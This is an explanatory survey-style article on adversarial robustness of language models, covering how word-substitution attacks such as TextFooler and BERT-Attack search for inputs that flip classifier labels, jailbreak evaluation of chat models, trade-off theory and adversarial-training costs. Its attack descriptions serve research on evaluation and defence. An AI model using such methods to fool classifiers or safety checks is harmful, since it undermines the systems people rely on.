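# Adversarial robustness and clean accuracy in language models: do defences without adversarial training avoid the trade-off?

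## What clean accuracy and robustness measure

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition, where changes invisible to people can alter the label a model gives a picture, but language models have a similar weakness. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers train a model on inputs altered to raise its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This multiplies the computation needed for training and often leaves the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary text. Developers of defences that need less computation claim to make models robust with little or no drop in accuracy. Several of the usual figures can improve while the model gets worse, so that claim needs careful checking.

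In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative. It labelled this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When they changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the classifier labelled the sentence positive, though few readers would take the new version for praise.

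### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model err, while its correct answer stays the same. That last condition is hard to guarantee for text because changing a word may change the meaning, and a reader can always see the change, whereas an image can be altered by amounts too small to see.

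Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model gets right under every permitted alteration. To compute it, an evaluator would have to define the permitted alterations, such as replacing any of a review's words with synonyms, and then check every resulting version. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, because a review with ten replaceable words and fifty candidate synonyms for each has more than a hundred million billion versions.

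Evaluators therefore run an attack, a program that searches for an altered version of each input that the model gets wrong. They report accuracy under attack, the share of inputs the model still gets right after that particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an input counts as right when the attack finds no error, even though a better search might have found one. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) kept the permitted alterations fixed and changed only the search, and showed that a quick search can miss errors that a slower one finds. The quick search fooled BERT, a widely used language model from Google, on 91.1% of movie reviews using 77 queries per review. The slower one fooled it on 95.0% using about 3,200.

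Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no alteration within a given region changes the model's answer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* that these methods can take a lot of computation. Most defences in this literature are reported with attack results only.

The remaining common measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns into errors:

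attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 texts right before an attack and 60 right after it. The attack has turned 860 of the 920 correct answers into errors, a success rate of 93.5%. Now suppose a defence damages the classifier, so that it gets 800 right before the attack and the same 60 after it. The success rate is now 740 out of 800, or 92.5%. By this measure the damaged classifier looks slightly more robust, even though it gets the same number of texts right under attack and 120 fewer right without one.

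Accuracy under attack can mislead in the opposite direction, as Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) observe in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 model to detect gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on related data. The earlier training raised clean accuracy from 74.3% to 80.6% and accuracy under attack slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%. But the attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct answers that the attack turned wrong, also rose, from 45.2% to 49.1%.

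A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the model's clean accuracy. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, left two generative models out of their benchmark because the models did poorly on unaltered text, which they argued would make good scores under attack misleading. They also report the average number of queries an attack needs, and treat a higher number as a sign that a model is harder to attack.

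### How word-substitution attacks search

Most robustness tests of text classifiers use one or more of four attacks: TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and BERT-Attack. In their usual form, these attacks need no access to the model's weights. They send the model text and read the predicted label and its confidence score.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe the procedure these attacks share. The program lists possible substitutes for each word and decides which words to replace first. It then replaces words one at a time, discards versions that break its limits on similarity or grammar, and stops once the model's answer changes.

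Jin and colleagues' TextFooler ranks words by how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls when each word is deleted, with an additional term for cases where the deletion changes the model's answer. Starting with the most important word, it looks up the fifty nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings (vectors that represent words) that other researchers had adjusted to draw synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It drops candidates that belong to a different part of speech or shift the embedding of the surrounding text too far. If any remaining candidate changes the model's answer, the program picks the one that best preserves the sentence's embedding and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

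Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model that had been fine-tuned (a pre-trained model trained further on a particular task) on one-sentence movie reviews, reducing its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed about one word in six and needed an average of 166 queries per review. When the researchers replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the damage therefore comes from the choice of words to replace, which the attack bases on the model's own confidence scores.

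BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another. It ranks words by masking each in turn, then takes substitutes from the words BERT predicts for that position. These candidates fit the context better than those from a fixed list, but BERT may predict an antonym as readily as a synonym, so the program filters out known antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers. On long movie reviews, it lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, while TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% with 1,134.

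PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and places no further limit on them. TextBugger mixes word substitutions with deliberate misspellings.

None of these programs takes account of any defence, whereas the designer of an adaptive attack knows how the defence works and builds the search around it. This matters because a defence may disturb the confidence scores that guide a standard attack without removing the errors the attack is meant to find. Wang and Lin note that TextAttack, the library from which many researchers take their attacks, contains only methods developed before 2021. If a recent defence withstands TextFooler at its default settings, that is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an adaptive attack, because TextFooler was designed before the defence existed.

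### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The measures above assume that an altered text still deserves its original label. Researchers who propose attacks usually check this on a small scale, and their results mostly support it. Jin and colleagues had two judges per task label 100 altered movie reviews along with the originals, and the labels of the two versions agreed 92% of the time. For longer reviews, *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that people were 2% less accurate on altered texts, and *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that their accuracy fell from 93% to 87%.

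Independent studies have reported less favourable results. Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two passages similar whenever they differ by only a few words, so they asked directly whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". In one of their examples, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" in a description of a film, so a classifier that changes its verdict is not making a mistake.

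They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people did agree, on average. Its success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short movie reviews and from 85.0% to 13.9% on longer ones. Some of the excluded successes may have been valid, because strict limits also reject good substitutions. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that raters accepted some of the changes that these limits exclude.

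Part of the trouble is that PWWS takes substitutes from WordNet's synonyms for any sense of a word. "Recommend", for example, can mean to speak well of something or to urge a course of action, and PWWS may use a synonym for either sense. Chiang and Lee automatically analysed 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles and found that 20.2% of the substitutes matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% matched a different sense of it. Their test is strict, since a substitute with the wrong sense can still leave the topic of an article clear.

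Hauser and colleagues give the harshest estimate, concluding that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They showed raters single substitutions in context and counted a substitution as valid if its average score was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree" that the meaning survives). An attack counted as valid only if all its substitutions were. If a share p of single substitutions is valid, an attack that makes i of them is valid with probability of roughly p to the power i. For TextFooler, where p is 24%, an attack with three substitutions has about a 1.4% chance of being valid. The calculation treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is untrue, although they expect the error to overstate the share of valid attacks. A more serious reservation is that the standard is stricter than the definition of an adversarial example requires,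 since a negative review can lose some of its meaning and remain plainly negative.

The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people on the labels of more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. Participants labelled 71.86% of the altered texts correctly. The study's headline result is that people would put the other 28.14% in a different class, but that figure includes ordinary human error, since participants labelled only 88.78% of the original texts correctly. The attacks account for the difference between the two accuracies, about 17 percentage points, which varies considerably between attacks. The table shows these results beside the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected.

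| Attack | Single substitutions rated as preserving meaning | Altered reviews that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| No attack | – | 88.8% |

For TextFooler, the gap between the altered and original texts is not statistically significant, so most of the errors it causes on short reviews are probably real errors, even if the altered sentences read badly. A sizeable minority of the errors caused by PWWS and BERT-Attack are not real errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose their texts to cover light and heavy alterations evenly, so their averages may differ from those in an ordinary test. They did not include TextBugger. Misspellings seem to do little harm to meaning. *HotFlip* (2017), which describes an attack on single characters, reports that participants' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to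 85.71%.

People also find it hard to fool a classifier by changing words while keeping the text's original sentiment. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers fooled the classifier about half the time, and other readers judged that only 58% of those successes kept the sentiment.

Invalid examples inflate an attack's success rate. In the earlier example, the classifier gave 920 correct answers and an attack overturned 860 of them. If the substitution had also changed the correct answer in 150 of those cases, roughly the proportion the survey suggests for BERT-Attack, the classifier's new answers in those cases would be right. It would have made only 710 errors, and the true success rate would be 77.2% instead of 93.5%. Accuracy under attack would also no longer be an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the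 attack went beyond the permitted alterations. Invalid examples also distort comparisons between defences, though probably less than they distort the absolute numbers. A defence that makes a model ignore the difference between "riveting" and "baffling" will score well against such an attack, partly because the model misses real changes in meaning.

### What makes a defence cheap

A defence can be called efficient for different reasons. One is that it needs no adversarial examples in training. Adversarial training has to search for damaging alterations while the model learns, often in several steps for every batch of text. A defence that skips this search avoids that computation, but it may still require training. Wang and colleagues present PURE, a module that removes the dominant direction from a text's embeddings, as such a defence. It uses no adversarial examples, but the model still needs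 ordinary fine-tuning with the module in place.

An engineer can add a training-free defence to a trained model without changing its weights. Such a defence is useful to anyone who cannot afford to retrain a large model or has no access to its training data.

A defence that requires no training can still add computation to every prediction for as long as the model is in use. Hauser and colleagues tested one that makes eight copies of every input, replaces up to 40% of the words in each at random, and adds up the model's outputs. The model therefore has to process eight texts for every one it receives. On news articles, the procedure cut TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 10.32%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 87.89%. When they first fine-tuned the model on texts with similar substitutions, the attack's success rate with the procedure was 3.93% and clean accuracy was 93.84%,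 about six percentage points higher than without fine-tuning.

### How the measures change for chat models

A chat model writes free text, so there is usually no single correct label to compare with its answer. Robustness here means that the model does not produce harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon, when someone tries to extract it. Evaluators take a set of harmful requests and apply an attack, often called a jailbreak, to each. The attack success rate is the share of requests that yield a harmful answer. A person or another model judges which answers count as harmful, so the rate for the same answers can vary with how strict the judge is.

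The range of permitted alterations is also much wider, because an attacker who wants a harmful answer does not need to keep the prompt natural or even readable. The attacker can append a string of meaningless characters, wrap the request in a story or spread it over several messages. Robustness under one attack is still an upper bound on robustness under all attacks, but the wider range may make that bound looser than it is for a classifier attacked with synonyms.

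Clean accuracy has two counterparts. The first is the model's score on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which a defence may lower. The second is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Evaluators often measure it with questions that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A chat model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, a more extreme version of the problem with the damaged classifier.

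## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and when it need not

Whether a defence can raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy depends partly on the task. On some tasks, no classifier can have both high robust accuracy and high clean accuracy. Where such a classifier does exist, any accuracy that a defence loses comes from how the model was trained. Most of the theory concerns images or artificial data, so it needs some adapting before it applies to text.

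### A task on which no classifier has both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, which is at least one half, and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 or −η when the label is −1, where η is small.

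Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.9, the average is a much better guide to the label than the strong feature.

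Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, which is much smaller than the ordinary variation in the weak features. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label gives their average the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. The same change cannot reverse the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition from later work by Ilyas and colleagues. A feature is any function f of the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x), the label times the feature, is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly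 useful, so it helps on clean inputs and misleads under attack.

The theorem that Tsipras and colleagues prove is that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can change every feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.9, the bound is 9δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows a robust accuracy of at most 9%, and a clean accuracy of 95% allows at most 45%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 90% on both measures, which is exactly what the bound allows at that clean accuracy. Going from 90% to 99% on clean inputs costs at least 81 percentage points of robust accuracy.

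The proof uses the attack described above, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. In slightly simplified notation, let A be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and B its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature does not. Both are averages over the two labels.

1. The strong feature is right with probability p, so the clean error is pA + (1 − p)B.
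2. Take an input whose strong feature is right, and reverse its weak features. It now looks just like a clean input with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature. The classifier errs on such clean inputs at rate B, and every answer that would be an error there is correct here. It therefore gets the attacked input right with probability B. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked input whose strong feature is wrong right with probability A. Accuracy under this attack is pB + (1 − p)A.
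3. The clean error is at most δ. Multiplying pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB ≤ δp/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p. The left side is therefore at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which cannot exceed δp/(1 − p). Robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under any one attack, so the bound holds for it too.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy shows why the bound is so severe. The strong feature is wrong on 10% of clean inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least nine-tenths of those inputs to keep its overall error rate to 1%. Under attack, 90% of inputs look like those inputs, but following the weak features gives the wrong answer.

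### What the theorem means for cheap defences

The proof uses nothing about the classifier except its error rates. Where the theorem's conditions hold, the bound therefore applies whether a defence uses adversarial training, transforms embeddings or puts a filter in front of an ordinary model.

A defence that needs less computation than adversarial training may still reach the same compromise. For some values of p and η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a type of linear classifier on their task gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p on both measures. An engineer who knew which features were weak could get the same result as adversarial training by deleting them and training in the ordinary way, although Tsipras and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is necessary here.

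They tried something similar on real data, training a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens. They used ordinary training but gave the classifier only the pixels that correlated best with the label. With few pixels, it was more robust than an adversarially trained classifier. As they added less correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell, so the trade-off remained even without adversarial training. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a related result by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that ordinary training was enough for robustness when the images contained only robust features. However, someone has to produce such images first.

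The bound depends on the robust feature being imperfect, since with p = 1 it would give perfect accuracy by itself, and on the permitted changes being large enough to reverse the weak features. Experiments on photographs appear to show such a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Tsipras and colleagues got 92.2% clean accuracy from ordinary training. Adversarial training gave 89.6% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2 parts in 255, and 79.6% when the limit was 8 parts. This drop does not prove that the theorem's conditions hold, because poor training could also cause it.

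### Two parts of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary, where its answer switches. The classifier that got 920 of 1,000 texts right before an attack and 60 afterwards has a natural error of 8% and a boundary error of at least 86%.

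A defence can raise natural error and still lower robust error if it lowers boundary error by more. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips that are as wide as the permitted change and alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but the permitted change can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

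This example works only because a permitted change can move an input into a strip where the correct answer is different. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls such changes relevant perturbations, and calls changes that keep the true class irrelevant perturbations. If an adversarial example must keep its correct answer, the altered inputs in the strips are not adversarial examples, and the perfect classifier has no robustness problem.

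Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average over the training data of

φ(f(X)·Y) + max φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ)

Here f(X) is a score whose sign gives the model's answer, Y is the true label (+1 or −1), and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The maximum is over all permitted alterations X′ of the input X. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean inputs. The second penalises differences between the scores for an input and its worst alteration, whatever the true label is. A large λ favours clean accuracy and a small one favours robustness. The method must search for a damaging X′ throughout training, so it takes as much computation as other forms of adversarial training.

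### When an accurate and robust classifier exists

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The paper calls classes r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. It proves that, for such classes, some classifier labels every input correctly even after the input is changed by any amount up to r.

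The classifier measures the distance from an input to each class and chooses the nearest. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change smaller than r, the input is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's choice stays the same.

They then measured four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 on at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack may change each value by at most 0.031. A gap of twice the permitted change is enough, and CIFAR-10's gap is nearly seven times that change. The smallest gap was 0.094, in a set of house-number photographs with the same permitted change, after they removed three faulty images out of 73,257. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because it uses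 normal distributions, which are unbounded, so inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together.

The measurements are weaker evidence than they appear, because a sample can look separated when the underlying classes are not. In the constructed task with 10,000 weak features, two random inputs with different labels will almost certainly differ by several units on at least one feature, while the permitted change is 0.06. A sample of any practical size would therefore pass Yang and colleagues' test, even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion about all inputs requires assuming that their samples are representative.

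Their training experiments give better reason to think that some of the cost is avoidable. On new CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained one had 83.5% and 43.5%. On the images used in training, the adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% under attack. Much of this accuracy and robustness did not generalise to new images.

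Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES on the house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both figures rose, so the first network had not reached the limit of what the task allows. Clean accuracy was still below the 96.7% that ordinary training with dropout achieved. Existing methods also still trade one measure against the other. On a set of larger photographs, putting more weight on robustness in TRADES lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 88.9% and raised accuracy under attack from 79.9% to 82.1%.

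### Too little training data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but networks fail to learn it because they have too little data. They reason that a person is already such a classifier, since people do not notice the usual adversarial changes to images. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument and replied that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, possibly because models use fragile features that people ignore.

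Raghunathan and colleagues show that training on altered examples can hurt accuracy even if every altered example has the correct answer. For example, suppose a linear model must learn three coefficients, whose true values are 1, 0 and some third number. Its only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third coefficient. Training picks the solution with the smallest coefficients that fits this example, so it sets the first two to 0. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer of 1, changes the first two coefficients to 0.5 each, because that is the smallest solution that fits both examples. The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second, which had been right by luck, is now wrong.

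Whether the model gets worse overall depends on the test inputs. If their variance is ten times as large in the second direction as in the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 times the smaller variance. An additional example that determined the second coefficient would remove the error. More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear problems the added examples do not increase the error if the training data as a whole cover every direction.

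On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. This seems to contradict earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, in which adversarial training could help clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and began to hurt it as more were added. (Some text classifiers also gain clean accuracy from adversarial training.) The two patterns may occur at different amounts of data. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training first widens and then closes as data accumulate, provided the changes to the inputs are too small to alter the correct answer. With larger changes, the gap remains however much data there is.

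Robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. Cagnetta and colleagues explain a finding by Schmidt and colleagues that, for two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, one example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of d. The problem can also arise when the classes do not overlap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes a case in which any line between the classes gives perfect clean accuracy, but only one gives perfect robustness. Finding that line takes examples close to the edge of each class, and the number needed depends on the dimension.

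The extra data need not have labels. In robust self-training, engineers first train an ordinary model and use it to label a large collection of unlabelled inputs. They then train a second model adversarially on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, with unlimited unlabelled data, this never raises clean error above that of the ordinary model. They also tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

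| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The additional images improved both measures for both methods, but clean accuracy stayed below that of ordinary training. When the permitted changes were rotations and small shifts of the picture, training on the worst of ten random changes raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. How much clean accuracy a model loses when trained for robustness therefore depends heavily on which changes it has to withstand.

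### What carries over to text

For text, the permitted changes usually come from a list. *S-GBT* (2026), which presents a method for certifying text classifiers, defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance among the word embeddings. It permits any version of a text in which each word is either the original or one of its synonyms. Other papers instead limit the number of changes. For example, *CluCERT* (2025) derives a guarantee that covers texts with up to a fixed number of changed words.

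The argument from separated classes also applies to text. If no text is a permitted version of two originals with different labels, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving every version the label of its original. Raghunathan and colleagues give synonym replacement as an example of a change that preserves the correct label. If every replacement were a true synonym, no text would be a version of two originals with different labels.

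Real lists are less reliable. Suppose a dataset contains "a riveting film", labelled positive, and "a baffling film", labelled negative, and each adjective is on the other's list. To be robust on the first text, a classifier must label both texts positive, but to be accurate on the second, it must label that text negative. A classifier that labels both correctly has a robust accuracy of zero on this pair, while one that labels both positive scores 50% on both clean and robust accuracy. These results match those in Zhang and colleagues' strips, and a better list would remove the conflict. Judging by Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the conflict should arise more often with substitutions from PWWS and BERT-Attack than with those from TextFooler.

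A test set may not reveal the resulting loss of accuracy, because few collections of reviews contain two texts that differ in a single adjective. A model that ignores the difference between "riveting" and "baffling" can usually rely on the rest of the review, and will err mainly on short texts where that word decides the label. A defended model can therefore lose a distinction that readers care about with almost no drop in clean accuracy. Liu's definitions suggest a way to check for this. Evaluators normally compare the model's answer on an altered text with the original label, but they could compare it with the altered text's correct label, which would require people to relabel the altered texts.

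The argument about weak features also applies to text if an attacker can replace enough words. Many words in a review are each weak evidence of its sentiment, but together they may predict it well. Suppose the positive words in a review outweigh the negative ones by ten units of evidence, and each substitution shifts the balance by two. An attacker then needs at least six substitutions to reverse the balance. If the attacker can replace only three words, a classifier can safely use this evidence. If the attacker can replace every word, the evidence may be as easy to reverse as in the constructed task. TextFooler succeeds after changing about one word in six, which shows that ordinary classifiers depend on words an attacker can replace. It doesn't show that all accurate classifiers have to depend on such words.

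In language, the effect of a word often depends on the words around it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that are necessary for predicting it but not sufficient, such as negation words. Engineers can train a model to ignore an irrelevant word without reducing its accuracy. But a model that ignored "not" would misread clean text, so to be robust to changes in such words, it has to learn how they combine with others.

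Experiments on language suggest that part of the loss in accuracy comes from the training method. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tests classifiers of medical articles on text in which 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms are replaced with synonyms or related concepts. With 30% synonym replacement, the training methods gave similar results. At 50% and above, scores fell less for models trained with masking, with or without adversarial training, than for the ordinary model or one with adversarial training alone. These drops are measured from each model's own starting score, so they do not show how much the training reduced accuracy on unaltered articles.

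Hauser and colleagues found lower clean accuracy with the defence that makes eight altered copies of every text. Fine-tuning the model on similarly altered texts recovered most of the loss, so the loss came mainly from running the model on a kind of text it had not seen in training.

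## Adversarial training of text classifiers

Engineers can train a text classifier adversarially by altering either the embeddings or the words. Altering words takes far more computation, and the two approaches affect clean accuracy differently.

### The objective and the search

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst permitted version of each text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write this as

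min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ]

Here X is the sequence of embeddings for a text, y is its correct label, f is the model, θ is the model's weights, and L is the loss. The perturbation δ is added to the embeddings, and ε limits its overall size. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the δ that makes the loss largest, and the engineer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss small.

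The perturbation applies to embeddings because each number in an embedding can change by a small amount, such as 0.01, whereas a word can only be replaced with another word. Zhu and colleagues assume that a small enough shift leaves the correct label unchanged. They call their attacker strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can reach points in the embedding space that no word occupies. That claim holds only if ε is large enough to reach the substitute words. If the embeddings of "riveting" and "gripping" are further apart than ε, training never covers replacing one with the other.

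Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a method that was already standard for images. Despite its name, the method climbs here, because the attacker wants a higher loss. For each batch of texts, it works as follows:

1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Run the model on X + δ and calculate the loss (the forward pass). Then work back through the network to find how the loss changes with each number in δ (the backward pass). The result is the gradient g.
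3. Move δ a fixed distance α in the direction of g, so that δ becomes δ + α·g/‖g‖.
4. If δ is now larger than ε, shrink it back to size ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K moves.
6. Run the model on the texts with the final δ, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

Adding random noise would take much less computation, but it has less effect. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) explains that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a small random shift hardly changes the loss. For example, a text of 20 tokens with 768 numbers per embedding has 15,360 dimensions. A random shift typically changes the loss by about 1/√15,360, or 1/124, as much as a shift of the same size along the gradient.

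### What the search costs

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. Adversarial training with K-step PGD takes K + 1 of each, K to find the perturbation and one to update the weights.

FreeLB, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, saves the last pair. A backward pass that calculates the gradient for δ can also calculate the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD makes no use of the weight gradients from its search. An earlier method, FreeAT, used them to update the weights after every move of δ, but this meant that each perturbation had been designed for weights that had since changed. FreeLB keeps the weights fixed during the search, averages the weight gradients from all K steps, and then makes one update:

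weight gradient = (1/K) × [ gradient at X + δ₀ + … + gradient at X + δₖ₋₁ ]

The model therefore learns from K versions of each text, as if the batch were K times larger, hence the name "free large-batch". With PGD, the model learns only from the last version, which is usually the most damaging.

| Training method | Pairs of passes per batch | With 3 steps | With 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
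| FreeLB | K | 3 | 10 |
| PGD | K + 1 | 4 | 11 |
| PGD, also training on the clean text | K + 2 | 5 | 12 |

FreeLB's saving limits how far the training versions can be from the random start. Its average stops at δₖ₋₁, so with three steps the model trains only on versions within two moves of that start. If each move has size 0.1, the distance is at most 0.2, however large ε is. Raising ε may therefore have little effect unless the engineer also takes more or larger steps.

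Dropout also complicates the search if it switches off different parts of the network at each step, because each update to δ is then based on a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts off for all K steps. This raised a FreeLB model's score from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Ordinary training gave 67.6.

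TAVAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training), a method by Li and Qiu, changes where the search for a perturbation starts. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that TAVAT gives each token its own starting noise, which is the same in every text. For example, "film" starts with the same perturbation in every review, and "dull" has a different one. Ordinary PGD would give both words new random noise each time. TAVAT still needs two passes for every gradient step.

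Measured running times are lower than these counts suggest. Altinisik and colleagues used PGD with three steps and trained on both clean and perturbed embeddings, which takes five pairs of passes in their published algorithm. Training took 158 minutes on long film reviews and 69 on short ones, compared with 79 and 38 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues, who developed PURE, likewise found that FreeLB with five steps took 2.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the running time may not depend on the number of passes, and a program may also do less work than the algorithm implies. Adversarial training on embeddings with a few steps can therefore take two or three times as long as ordinary training.

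### Training on altered text

Engineers can instead train a model on sentences with real word swaps, like those an attacker would send, but finding damaging swaps is slow. Even TextFooler's quick search averages more than a hundred queries on a one-sentence review, each requiring a forward pass. Three-step PGD needs four forward and four backward passes for the same text.

Altinisik and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT on long reviews took 1,494 to 1,601 minutes when they generated altered texts during training, about 19 to 20 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On short reviews, it took about 12 to 13 times as long. A2T, one of the attacks they used, needed about six seconds to produce a single example.

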